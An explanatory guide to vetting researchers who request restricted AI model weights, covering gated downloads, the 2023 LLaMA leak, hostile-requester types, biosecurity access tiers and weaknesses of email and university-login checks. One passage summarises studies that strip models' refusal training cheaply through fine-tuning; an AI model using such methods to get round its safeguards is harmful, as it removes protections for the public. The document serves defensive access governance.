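# How to vet researchers who ask for restricted AI model weights

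## Why access to restricted weights depends on knowing the requester

Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how a trained AI model turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run and alter the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep the weights on their own servers and offer access through an application programming interface (API), which lets users send prompts over the internet and receive the model's answers. Restricted weights fall between these two arrangements because only approved people may download them.

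A gatekeeper, which may be the developer, the website that distributes the model, or a body acting for either, must approve each request for restricted weights. The requester is often a stranger who has supplied an email address, the name of a university and a few lines about a project. The gatekeeper can test those claims by methods ranging from checking the email domain to commissioning a background investigation, but every method takes resources and misses something. How much checking is justified depends on what the requester could do with the weights and whether they need them at all.

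### Which research needs the weights

Much safety research does not require access to a model's weights. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published work and interviewed AI researchers to find out what kind of access each field relies on. Researchers who measure a model's capabilities or safety mostly observe its behaviour, so they can usually work by sending prompts and reading the answers, preferably after some fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples). Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how a model arrives at its output, need much more access, and often have to inspect the model's internal values and change them while it runs. Some interviewees had dropped research agendas because they lacked access, including work on behaviours that only the most capable systems show.

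Researchers may also want a local copy to replicate a developer's claims or to work on sensitive data that must stay on particular premises. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, lists both reasons.

But a researcher who needs to see inside a model does not always need a copy of its weights. Bucknall and Trager recommend "research APIs" that would let outsiders fine-tune a model and see the probabilities behind its answers, and would keep old versions available so that researchers can finish a study on the model they began with. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) extends the idea to full "white-box" access, in which researchers examine a model's internals through an API or on the developer's premises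 while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The same paper warns that a user who sees enough of the internals may be able to reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even weights, so this kind of remote access calls for some vetting too. Even the more modest research APIs may involve some vetting, because Bucknall and Trager ask developers to provide those features "at least for sufficiently trusted researchers", which leaves open whether anyone else should have them.

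A gatekeeper can reasonably ask every requester why remote access would not be enough. Some requesters will have a good answer, because a remote service supports only the operations its designers built into it, and few developers are required to provide such a service.

### What the gatekeeper gives up with a download

An API host can log and limit what a user does, and can close the user's account. It loses these controls once the user downloads the weights. Tse and colleagues note that the developer then cannot monitor how people deploy the model, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. The licence still formally binds the requester, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, doubt that this has much effect. They point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited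 it.

The safeguards inside the model are also weak protection. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but others can undo that training with little money or data. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the experiments: Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, Yang and colleagues got a similar result with roughly a hundred training examples, and Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken the safeguards by accident. Account access can allow this too, as Zhan and colleagues showed by removing the protections from a closed model through its own fine-tuning API. However, the host of that API can delete the altered model and block the customer.

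Open-weight models also cannot be recalled after release. They "come with no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it. Özcan and colleagues are writing about public release, and a restricted download is a smaller step because it begins with one copy held by one person. If that person keeps it safe, little has happened. But the requester can pass the file on, and the model then becomes, in effect, open-weight without anyone having decided that it should.

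Tse and colleagues observe that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which concentrates the misuse risk among well-resourced actors. But someone without those resources can still leak the weights, because uploading the file doesn't require running the model. Restricting access also protects the public only while nothing comparable is freely available. Özcan and colleagues point out that when one company considers a model too dangerous to publish, another may publish it after minimal evaluation.

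### Gated models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a model hub, a website that stores and distributes models from many developers. A model's author can gate the files, so that users must request access before downloading them. Under the procedure in Hugging Face's official documentation, *Gated models*, the user logs in and agrees to share a username and email address with the author. Each person must apply individually, so a university or company cannot obtain access for all its staff with a single application.

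By default, approval is automatic. Anyone who shares their contact details gets the files, and the author gets a list of names. To choose who gets access, the author must switch to manual approval, which places each request in a queue to accept or reject. The author can also add questions to the form, using free-text boxes, tick-boxes, dates, a list of countries or a menu of intended uses. Authors with many applicants can screen them elsewhere and have a script enter the decisions. Meta did this for the first release of Llama 2, when users applied on Meta's own website.

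The documentation describes no step in which Hugging Face checks what an applicant has written. The closest is an option to block users in the European Union, which infers each user's location from their IP address. Hugging Face's sample gate, *Request access to My-Gated-Model*, requires a certificate in research ethics, but applicants type their affiliation and a link to the certificate into a text box, so someone has to open the link to check it. Stanford's Shah Lab, which hosts gated medical models, does this checking itself and reports in the forum thread *Gated Models* that it rejects users whose forms contain errors. Other hubs may verify more than Hugging Face does.

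A model's author on Hugging Face can withdraw access at any time, but this only prevents further downloads and does not remove copies the user already has. A rejected user cannot apply again for the same model unless the author intervenes, for instance with the newer "reset" status, which Hugging Face describes as cancelling the earlier decision and inviting a fresh request. Wrongly approving a request is a more serious mistake than wrongly rejecting one, and the author cannot undo it once the user has downloaded the weights.

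### The LLaMA leak of 2023

The best-known failure of this kind of access control happened at Meta. On 24 February 2023 the company announced LLaMA, a language model in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion weights. Meta (2023) promised access "on a case-by-case basis", under a noncommercial research licence, to academic researchers, people affiliated with organisations in government, civil society and academia, and industry laboratories.

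On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, a torrent of the model appeared on the anonymous message board 4chan, according to The Verge's article *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. A torrent is a file-sharing link that lets downloaders copy pieces from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's own code page to "save bandwidth". Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked copy with the version Meta distributed and told The Verge that they matched.

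Meta tried to get copies of the model taken down. On 20 March, a firm acting for Meta sent the code-hosting site GitHub a copyright notice about a repository called "llama-dl", and GitHub applied it to the original and its copies, 403 repositories in total. The model stayed in circulation. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, quoted in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, thought Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", with a model still relatively closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it.

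No one has publicly established who leaked the file. Meta declined to answer The Verge's questions about its origin. In a statement printed in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, the company acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", but did not say whether any of them had succeeded or whether the torrent came from one of them. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* claimed that the uploader had left an identifying code, meant for tracing leaks, in the files. The Verge, Vice and CyberScoop do not report this, and it should be treated as unverified.

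Meta's announcement also did not explain how it judged applicants. In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked the company how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023). Hawley's office said in the accompanying press release, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), that the vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal". It inferred this from how quickly the model leaked. The inference may well be right, but the model could have leaked just as quickly if Meta had checked everybody carefully and one properly approved researcher had uploaded the file. Stricter checks on identity and employment would have done very little to stop that researcher, though they would have helped against an impostor.

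The leak is better evidence of how copies spread than of how much harm they do. The Verge quoted researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had found no documented cases of the malicious uses of language models that others had predicted. Nellis reported for Reuters in March 2023, soon after the leak, that Meta would keep releasing models to approved researchers. In July, when it made Llama 2 openly available, Meta said it had received more than 100,000 requests for the first model.

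### Four kinds of hostile requester

Nobody outside Meta can say what type of person got past its access controls, so it makes sense to judge any vetting method against several types. Four are enough for most purposes.

A lone impostor claims a name or job that belongs to someone else or is made up. This person has little money and limited patience, and may only want to try the model or embarrass its owner. A check works against them if passing it takes more effort than they are willing to make.

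An organised group of fraudsters can buy or forge documents, prepare many applications at once, and learn from each rejection what the gatekeeper looks for before applying again. It can also mount a Sybil attack, in which one actor runs many false identities, for example to have them recommend one another.

An insider with a real post may apply under their own name while intending to pass the weights on, whether for money or out of conviction. Their university, email address and publications are genuine, and every statement in the application may be true, so checking these facts will not reveal the intention. The checks do give the gatekeeper a real name and an employer to complain to, which may discourage some insiders.

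A state can apply through a front institution, an organisation whose stated purpose or ownership hides whom it serves. The institution can have a building, a payroll and honest staff, some of whom may not know where their results go. A state can also wait for years and afford the hardware for the largest models.

These descriptions overlap. A state can recruit an insider or hire fraudsters, and a gatekeeper can seldom tell from a single application which of the four it might be facing.

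### Two ways to be wrong

A gatekeeper makes a false acceptance by approving a requester it should have refused, and a false rejection by refusing one it should have approved. A stricter check usually reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, so the gatekeeper needs some idea of how much harm each error does.

A gatekeeper can tolerate less risk when releasing weights than when granting API access, because nobody can cut off a hostile user who has downloaded the weights. Let p be the probability that a requester is hostile, B the benefit of approving a genuine researcher, and L the loss from approving a hostile one. Approval is worthwhile on average when (1 − p) × B is greater than p × L, or equivalently when p is below B / (B + L). Suppose, for illustration, that a hostile API user does nine times as much harm as a genuine one does good before the host notices and closes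 the account. The gatekeeper can then accept a risk of up to 10 per cent. If the same person could do 999 times as much harm with the weights, the tolerable risk falls to 0.1 per cent. Nobody has measured L for a real model, and it would differ greatly between models. For LLaMA in 2023 it may have been modest.

The problem gets worse as the number of hostile requesters grows. If a hundred of them each have an independent 2 per cent chance of passing the checks, two will get through on average. A host that grants access through accounts would then have two users to find and remove. But if the host gives out the weights, a single accepted requester can publish the file for the other ninety-nine, and the chance that at least one gets through is about 87 per cent.

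A gatekeeper should not refuse every request it has doubts about. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, argue that overly tight access can delay safety research in a period when it may be especially valuable, before riskier models arrive. This harm is also harder for the gatekeeper to see, because abandoned studies, unlike leaked models, do not make the news. The gatekeeper can correct a false rejection through an appeal or a second application, where the system permits one. It can also reduce the harm by offering the refused requester API access, which would be enough for many behavioural evaluations but of little use to someone whose project involves changing the model's internals.

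## What a vetting process has to establish

A request for restricted weights rests on five claims, which need different kinds of evidence:

- The requester is a real person who is not also applying under other names.
- The requester belongs to the institution that the application names.
- The requester is a competent researcher.
- The project needs the weights, so API access would not be enough.
- The requester will not misuse the weights or pass them on.

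The gatekeeper has to establish whether the project needs the weights and what the requester will do with them. Identity, affiliation and competence matter mostly as indirect evidence. For instance, a university post suggests that the requester has some training, but doesn't guarantee that they will use a dangerous model safely.

These claims are easy to confuse because one credential can support several of them. Academic publishers have the same difficulty, since journals also deal with strangers and most ask for little more than a working email address. *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing* (2024), a report from their trade association, the International Association of Scientific, Technical & Medical Publishers (STM), separates trust in a person's identity (is the real person in control of this account?) from trust in what that person claims about themselves. Someone with a verified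 passport may never have done research, and an impressive list of publications may belong to someone other than the person presenting it. If it had to choose, STM would prefer the verified person with no record, because the publisher can at least hold that person to account.

### What each credential supports

The table below shows how well ten kinds of evidence support each of the five claims. "Yes" means a properly run check gives good evidence for the claim, "partly" means it gives some, and "no" means it gives little or none. The ratings are judgements, and they assume that nobody has forged the evidence or stolen an account.

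| Evidence | Real, unique person | Belongs to the institution | Competent researcher | Project needs the weights | Will not misuse or leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply from a personal email address | No | No | No | No | No |
| Reply from an institutional email address | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Login through the institution's own system | Partly | Partly; yes if the system reports a current role | No | No | No |
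| Government identity document matched to a live face | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Publication record or ORCID profile | No | Partly | Yes, if the record is the requester's own | No | No |
| Sponsorship by a university's signing official | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Vouching by a trusted researcher | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Project plan and grant documents | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
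| Search for hidden affiliations | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Background investigation | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |

Some of these ratings are low because the checks reveal little about the requester. Lloyd (2026), in *Moving from Identifier to Identity for Researchers*, points out that clicking a link in a confirmation email shows that the requester controls the address, but not who they are. A university login is somewhat better. The requester signs in on the university's own page, and the university's server tells the gatekeeper that the login succeeded. But STM warns that many institutions give logins to people who are not active academics. The server can report whether the user is staff, a student or an alumnus, but does not always do so. Many universities also withhold the user's name for privacy reasons, so the gatekeeper may learn only that somebody at the university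 signed in.

An identity document ties an account to a person, but it doesn't show that the person has no other account. The gatekeeper can detect a second account only if it keeps enough information to compare applicants.

No row has a "yes" in the last column, because credentials describe a person's past and present, and the gatekeeper wants to know what they will do after the download. The usual substitute is accountability. *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing*, Northover's slide presentation of STM's later work, lists accountability with identity and evidence of work as things verification should provide, and defines it as "a route to consequences". But consequences deter people only if they expect someone to trace the misuse back to them. If two hundred approved researchers hold identical copies of a model and one copy leaks, the gatekeeper can't tell from their verified names who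 leaked it. After the LLaMA leak, nobody publicly established who was responsible.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a graduate left her university two years ago but can still answer messages sent to her address there. Lloyd recommends repeating the email check from time to time, which would catch people whose universities have closed their mailboxes. This graduate would pass every time, and a repeat check is of little use once she has the weights. The gatekeeper needs the university to confirm her current role. If the university says she has left, that shows only that her stated affiliation is out of date. She may still be competent and have a good project, and she could reapply as an independent researcher.

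If a thief takes over a real professor's account, the post, the publications and even the project listed in the application may all be true of the professor. Checking these facts more carefully will not help, because the applicant is not the professor. The gatekeeper could stop most such thieves by matching an identity document to a live face, or by calling the professor on a number taken from the university's website rather than from the application.

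A respected scientist may have an undeclared second employer. His university will confirm his post and his colleagues will honestly vouch for his work, but neither rules out a tie to another organisation that wants the weights. The gatekeeper has to ask him directly about other employers and then look for any he has not declared. An undeclared post may be harmless consulting, so finding one is a reason to ask more questions, not proof of bad intent.

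A gatekeeper that insists on a university address will refuse a researcher with no employer, even if she is skilled and her identity and project are genuine. STM suggests that stronger proof of identity could make up for a missing affiliation. This would reliably establish who she is, but her ability to do the research would need separate evidence, such as published work, and she would still have no employer who could supervise her or investigate a complaint.

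### NTI's framework for biological AI tools

A gatekeeper also has to decide how much evidence to demand for a particular model. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) offers a scheme for models trained on biological data, such as those that predict how proteins interact or design new ones. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organisation, published it. Carter and Butchello worry mainly that someone could use such a model to design a dangerous pathogen.

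One framework sorts models into four risk levels by how much their abilities would help with misuse. A model moves up if its developers trained or tested it on new experimental data, if it can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many kinds of organism. At every level above the lowest, someone who wants the full model (code, training data and weights) must meet a stricter standard than someone who will use it through an API.

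| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of protein or genome sequences, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy that evade existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
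| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new data on how variants behave | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

Google DeepMind already vets people who want the weights of AlphaFold3, its model for predicting protein structure. Anyone can use a version on the company's server, but only users who demonstrate an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights.

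Carter and Butchello then list checks for each class of user, and the checks accumulate as the risk rises. To accept someone as an identifiable, legitimate user, the gatekeeper runs an automated check on an email address or phone number and looks for a tie to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools. Evidence of this tie can be an institutional email address, membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation of the affiliation. For an unfamiliar institution, the gatekeeper looks for a website or other public information.

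For a user "with a reason to access the tool", the gatekeeper checks identity more firmly, with a phone or video call or a government document. It also checks that the person is part of the scientific community. Evidence can include publications, an ORCID record, conference appearances or public information about the employer's mission. If this evidence is inconclusive, the gatekeeper can again accept a reasonable explanation. Users should also complete training on preventing misuse, if a course exists.

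A user with a specific project must also document it. The gatekeeper can check grant papers, look for evidence that the institution supports or oversees the work, or contact someone else there who knows the plans.

The scheme covers the five claims unevenly. It doesn't require firm proof of identity until the middle class of checks, so a thief with a working university account could obtain the full weights of a level 2 model. That may be acceptable, since level 2 models are supposed to be low-risk. The treatment of need is harder to defend. Users "with a reason" don't have to say what the reason is. Even at level 4, requesters have to show only that the project requires the tool, not that it requires a copy of the weights. A researcher whose project would run well through an API could therefore pass every check and download the model. A gatekeeper who adopts the scheme should also ask whether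 remote access would be enough.

None of the checks deals with the scientist's undeclared employer either. A colleague who confirms the project plans may know nothing about his other work.

Carter and Butchello rely mainly on licences to stop users passing a model on. At level 2, the licence should let recipients share the model only with other identifiable, legitimate users, so in effect each recipient has to vet the next. At levels 3 and 4, it should forbid further sharing, and developers could require a signature instead of a click. They also suggest hosting the weights in a protected environment where approved users can work with them but cannot export them. This would do more than a signature to prevent leaks, but users would not have their own copy.

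### How NTI developed the framework

Carter and Butchello began with six case-study interviews of people who had managed, or considered managing, access to biological tools and data. They interviewed fifteen more people about an early version of the framework, then circulated a full draft before an online workshop on 24 September 2025. The resulting framework is informed expert opinion, which they call guidance rather than a prescription. They did not test the checks on a set of genuine and fraudulent applicants, and they report no rates of false acceptance or false rejection.

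The organisations in the case studies also had little experience of vetting strangers. One foundation dealt mostly with people it already knew and had felt no need for formal checks. A US national laboratory ran its epidemic model only for federal agencies and briefed them on the results. Three other organisations were still deciding how their access systems would work. Many interviewees predicted that simple registration with an affiliation check would reduce risk without much burden on users.

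The authors expect developers with small budgets or high staff turnover to struggle even with the level 2 checks, and they recommend shared platforms that would do the vetting for many tools. According to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by an academic who sits on promotion committees, these committees reward researchers for publishing open code and weights and mostly do not count a managed release as a comparable achievement. An academic developer who chose a managed release would therefore do extra work for less credit, and shared platforms may not solve that problem.

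The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, is designing one such platform. Carter and Olsen, in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, describe a system in which users face stricter verification as they seek riskier capabilities. People who need the full range of data and tools will also have contracts with CEPI and its partners, so CEPI will know more about them than it could learn from a form. CEPI wants to set clear, objective criteria in advance, but participants at its meetings wanted decisions about trusted users to depend on context, partly because measures of legitimacy tend to favour established, well-funded institutions. Fixed criteria are easier to apply consistently, but they leave less room for unusual applicants who are genuine. CEPI has only just begun developing the platform, so it cannot yet report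 how well any compromise works.

### Customer screening by gene-synthesis companies

Carter and Butchello took many of their checks from companies that make DNA and other nucleic acids to order. These companies compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If the sequence isn't meaningfully similar to any of them, good practice is to check that the customer has an institutional affiliation. If it is similar to one, the company looks more closely at who the customer is and what the material is for, and often asks for documents showing that the institution is legitimate and for signed approval from its biosafety officer.

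NTI modeled level 2 of its framework on the light check for harmless orders, and levels 3 and 4 on the closer examination. The companies treat dangerous orders more strictly than even level 4 requires. Level 1 requires no checks, because a biological AI tool does not supply the physical material needed to build what it designs.

Another difference is a reason for more caution. A synthesis company sees every order and can stop any that looks dangerous. Its light check on ordinary customers is tolerable because it also screens the sequences they order. A gatekeeper who releases weights has no such second check, whereas an API host can screen each request, for example by flagging a user who asks a general-purpose model for designs related to a high-risk pathogen.

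Carter and Butchello give no figures for the time or cost of customer screening. They refer readers to the findings of a 2020–2023 working group on customer screening and to several later papers. One organisation in their case studies expected to spend staff time verifying each user of its AI tool and data, but did not estimate how much.

### STM's framework for verifying researchers

STM followed its 2024 report with a draft Researcher Identity Verification Framework in March 2025, open for comment until 31 May. STM's announcement, *New digital identity framework aims to strengthen research integrity in scholarly publishing*, recommends that publishers build on existing systems, such as university logins and ORCID, and offer other ways to verify researchers who cannot use them.

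Under the framework, a publisher first assesses how much harm a false identity could do in a given role at a given journal. It then chooses suitable ways to verify people, decides how much trust the results justify, and adjusts the process as it learns more about fraud. The Publication Plan's *Restoring trust in science* (2025) lists some of the methods: confirming an institutional email address, signing in through ORCID, or showing a passport or driving licence. Northover adds university logins and phone or video calls. He also recommends ORCID "trust markers", entries in a researcher's record that an organisation has confirmed, and advises publishers to ask which organisation confirmed each one.

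In *Balancing Trust and Accessibility*, Heard considers how a publisher could put this into practice. He works for IEEE, an engineering society that publishes journals, and proposes keeping verification separate from sign-in, providing a manual fallback for people whom the standard methods do not suit, and starting with reviewers and editors, because fraud in those roles carries more risk.

STM treats its methods largely as alternatives, whereas NTI combines its checks. Offering alternatives helps researchers who lack a particular credential, but the methods do not all support the same claims. A passport identifies a person, and an institutional email address suggests an employer. A journal may accept either, since both give it someone to pursue if a paper turns out to be fraudulent. A gatekeeper that wants to know both who the requester is and where they work cannot accept one in place of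 the other. If it offers alternatives, it should first decide which claims each applicant must support and then allow different evidence for the same claim.

No evidence yet shows how much fraud STM's framework prevents. ChronosHub's *Trust Through Verification* (2025), a webinar hosted by a company designing such checks, described their effect on research integrity as "still a hypothesis". In April 2026 Lloyd, a member of the STM group behind the work, wrote that relatively little had changed and that most editorial systems still accepted personal email addresses as proof of identity.

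Even good results for publishers would not transfer directly to model weights. Most of the fraud that concerns Lloyd comes from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated research and create false identities in bulk. They depend on low costs, so he expects even a small extra expense per identity to make much of their work unprofitable. A journal that cuts its fake reviewers from a hundred to ten has made progress, and it can retract the bad papers that still get through. A gatekeeper that lets ten hostile requesters download the weights instead of a hundred may be no better off, since it takes only one of them to leak the weights.

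## Institutional email and affiliation checks

A university email address is the easiest evidence of affiliation for a gatekeeper to ask for. According to Carter and Butchello, GISAID, a database through which researchers share virus genomes, requires users to register with an institutional address and accept the terms of use before they can see the data. A login through the university's own system is stronger evidence but harder to arrange.

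### The email check

The gatekeeper compares the email domain, the part of the address after the "@", with a list of recognised institutions' domains. It then sends a link or a code to the address. As Lloyd pointed out, a reply proves only that the requester controls the address.

A requester with an institutional email address may not currently work or study at that institution, since an address can outlast the affiliation by years. SheerID's *How to Prevent Student Offer Abuse* warns retailers that many schools hand out addresses before classes start and that many people keep theirs long after graduating. SheerID sells a service that confirms enrolment by other means, so it has a commercial reason to stress the faults of email checks. But REFEDS (2023), an international group that sets standards for academic logins, also leaves universities free to keep a departing user's account open.

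A gatekeeper that relies on another service to verify an email address may not know who verified it or when. GÉANT, the association of European research networks, notes that the usual data field records only whether the address has been verified.

### Looking up the institution

Somebody has to maintain the list of recognised domains and decide how to handle institutions missing from it. Applicants whose school is not on SheerID's list can ask the company to add it and can upload documents for a reviewer to examine. In early 2026 the company began using AI to research these requests and shorten the wait (SheerID, 2026).

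A professional-looking website is poor evidence that an institution exists. In December, the U.S. Department of Education (2025) warned students about fake colleges whose sites use AI-generated content, and published a list on which some names resemble those of real schools. A reviewer should start from an independent source, such as a national register of universities, and check that it gives the same domain as the application. This works for universities in countries with good registers, but less well for small research institutes. A registered institution may still be a front for somebody else.

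Even a successful lookup establishes only that the institution is real. The gatekeeper still has to connect the requester to it.

### Logging in through the university

Federated login lets outside websites rely on a university's login without seeing the user's password. The university's server sends the gatekeeper a digitally signed message about the user, and the gatekeeper checks the signature to confirm the message is genuine.

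The gatekeeper doesn't need a separate agreement with every university, because institutions in a country usually join a federation with common rules, such as InCommon in the United States. A service called eduGAIN connects the federations. At the end of 2025 it linked 83 federations and 6,202 identity providers, the servers that log people in, according to GÉANT's *Report on Trust and Identity Services, Enabling Communities and Incubator* (2026). The federations of Burkina Faso, Ghana, Malawi, Tanzania and Togo joined during the period the report covers.

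The user's affiliation is the most useful part of the message. AARC's *Guidelines for expressing affiliation information* describes the format as a role followed by a domain, so a professor might appear as "faculty@example.edu". A gatekeeper can then accept staff automatically and send alumni to a reviewer, which it cannot do with only an email address.

Universities send different information to different services. Internet2 (2024), which runs InCommon, set out three categories of access in a draft guide. Services in all three receive the user's organisation and affiliation, but only those in the "personalized" category receive an email address. To qualify for that category, a service must show that it needs personal information. A gatekeeper for restricted weights would have a strong case, since it has to know whom it is approving.

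Even so, many universities may not release the user information that a gatekeeper needs. GÉANT calls getting this information released one of the biggest barriers for services, and reports that adoption of the newer categories is at a very early stage. About a third of identity providers support an older category for research services. A gatekeeper that made federated login compulsory would lose genuine requesters whose universities send too little information, so it needs another way to vet them.

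### What the login proves, and for how long

A successful login shows that somebody used a university account. The gatekeeper can infer more about that person if the university identified them carefully when it issued the account. REFEDS defines three levels of identity checking. At the lowest, users may only have stated who they are. At the middle level, the university has looked at identity evidence that appears to be genuine and to belong to the user. At the highest, it has also checked the evidence against a trusted source and examined any security features.

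The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology gives an example of what a German university might send about a user. The user in the example reaches the middle level of identity assurance and has an account good enough for the university's own administrative systems. The account would pass "Cappuccino", the REFEDS profile for low-risk research, but fail "Espresso", the profile for services that need a verified identity. A gatekeeper could demand Espresso for dangerous weights, but it would then have to refuse this user or verify their identity itself.

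None of these levels shows that the person logging in is the account's owner. REFEDS therefore advises services that need high assurance to also require multi-factor authentication, a second proof such as a code from the user's phone. This helps against a thief who has only the password. If the gatekeeper still suspects a theft, it may struggle to reach the right person at the university, because GÉANT's *eduGAIN report* (2025) found that only 35 per cent of identity providers listed a security contact.

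A reported affiliation can be out of date. Under the REFEDS standard, a university can promise that its login system will reflect a change in someone's recorded role within 31 days, or within one working day. That period starts when the university updates its records, which may be some time after the person leaves. Some universities end a student's status on graduation day, while others let it run until the end of the next semester. Staff may also have a grace period, and a busy personnel office can be late in recording departures.

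Suppose a student graduates in June from a university that keeps her status active until December. If its login system then takes the full 31 days to update, it could still identify her to a gatekeeper as a student in January, seven months after she finished, even though the university had complied with the standard.

Late updates to a university's affiliation records are a temporary problem for an online service, which can ask for a new login every month and eventually shut out people who have left. A gatekeeper releasing weights can usefully check only once, just before the download. It should ask for a fresh login then, especially if weeks have passed since the requester applied, and should prefer a promise to update records within one day where the university offers one.

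Federated login also helps a little in detecting duplicate applications. A university that follows the REFEDS rules on unique identifiers gives each identifier to one person and never reassigns it, so the gatekeeper can recognise an account that has applied before. The gatekeeper would not recognise the same person using an account at another university.

### The AlphaFold 3 request form

Researchers who want the weights of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, must fill in a request form. The form, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, has these fields on its first page:

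- an organisational email address
- the address of a Google account, with which the requester will log in to download the weights
- full name
- country or region of residence
- the full name of the non-commercial organisation
- the organisation's country or region
- a link to the organisation's public website

If the organisation has no website, the requester can link to another public page that shows it exists, such as a LinkedIn page or an official company listing. A company listing is stronger evidence because it normally means that somebody registered the organisation with an authority, whereas a LinkedIn page takes little effort to create. Accepting either helps small institutes, but a gatekeeper for a more dangerous model should check further if the requester provides only a LinkedIn page.

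According to Boston University's instructions for its own researchers, a second page then asks whether the requester intends to share the weights with colleagues, for example on a computing cluster. If Google approves the request, it emails a download link to the organisational address. An impostor who entered a real professor's address would not receive the link without access to the professor's mail, but a former student whose mailbox still worked would.

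Google aims to respond within two to three business days. Boston University reports waits of a few hours to a few days, and warns that its computing staff cannot intervene if Google rejects a request. It also warns that faculty and staff whose university mail runs on Outlook must enter a Gmail address in the second field, because Google rejects requests that give the university address there. A genuine professor can therefore be rejected for entering the wrong email address.

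Google does not use the form to ask about the requester's position, publications, supervisor or project. Nor does it ask why the free hosted version would not be enough, although Google DeepMind says that version handles a more limited set of molecules. The conditions of use suggest that Google restricts the weights mainly for commercial reasons, since recipients must not use them for commercial work or use the model's output to train a similar model. The form is a reasonable way to enforce these conditions. But it is a much lighter check than Carter and Butchello propose for high-risk biological models, and Google's use of it is not evidence that it would be enough for such a model.

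Google does more than many organizations that control access to model weights to make leaks traceable. Each copy of the weights contains a unique identifier tied to the form submission, which could link a leaked copy to a single request. Google may also keep records of the request and download for an extended period, even if the user deletes their Google account.

But that submission may not lead to the culprit. The identifier would point to an innocent person if a thief had applied through a professor's stolen account or taken the file from an honest researcher's computer. Google also does not say on the form whether the identifier would survive changes to the file.

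Tracing is harder still when many people at a university use one copy. Google's terms allow sharing within an organisation, but universities have read them differently. Boston University tells each user to request a personal copy and to answer "No" to the question about sharing. Monash University's *AlphaFold 3* page gives the same rule, so that users understand the legal limits. Arizona State University has stopped keeping the weights in a central location because of the terms, according to its *Alphafold 3 Usage on Sol*. The University of York's *AlphaFold 3* page says researchers who fill in the university's own form should automatically gain access on its cluster within 24 hours.

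If a shared copy leaked, Google could use the identifier to trace it to whoever had requested it, but the university would need good logs to find out which user was responsible. Personal copies make that user easier to identify, but they also mean more downloads for Google to approve and more files that somebody could steal.

### Invented students with real addresses

The largest known fraud against academic checks in the United States involves "ghost students". Criminals enrol at colleges under false or stolen identities, usually to collect financial aid, and then disappear. Community colleges are the main targets because they admit almost everyone who applies.

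At some colleges, most applications have been suspect. Fortune (2025) reported that a fraud-detection system called LightLeap had flagged 65.3 per cent of 7,129 applications (4,652) in California's Lassen district and 34.6 per cent of 49,837 in the Citrus district. Some of the flagged applicants may have been genuine, since the software identifies only suspected fraud.

In autumn 2022, Lane Community College in Oregon, which had roughly 5,000 students, received about 1,000 applications in a weekend, soon after it had simplified its application process. Staff noticed similar phone numbers and email addresses across hundreds of them. According to Fortune (2025), the college then disabled about 1,000 student email addresses. It had evidently issued working addresses on its own domain in the names of people who did not exist or had not applied. Until the college disabled them, anyone controlling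 those accounts could have passed an ordinary email check.

Fraudsters sometimes want more than financial aid. Amanda Gerut, the Fortune journalist who covered the fraud, told PBS News that some schemes aim to get the ".edu" address, which she compared to "a gold bar". The State University of New York's warning, *Application, Enrollment, Financial Aid and Service/Digital Resource Fraud* (2025), adds that enrolled students at many colleges also get access to servers and software.

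Criminals persist with ghost-student fraud because it is lucrative. A federal investigator told ABC News that the government had investigated more than $350 million in such fraud over five years and that his office had more than 200 open investigations.

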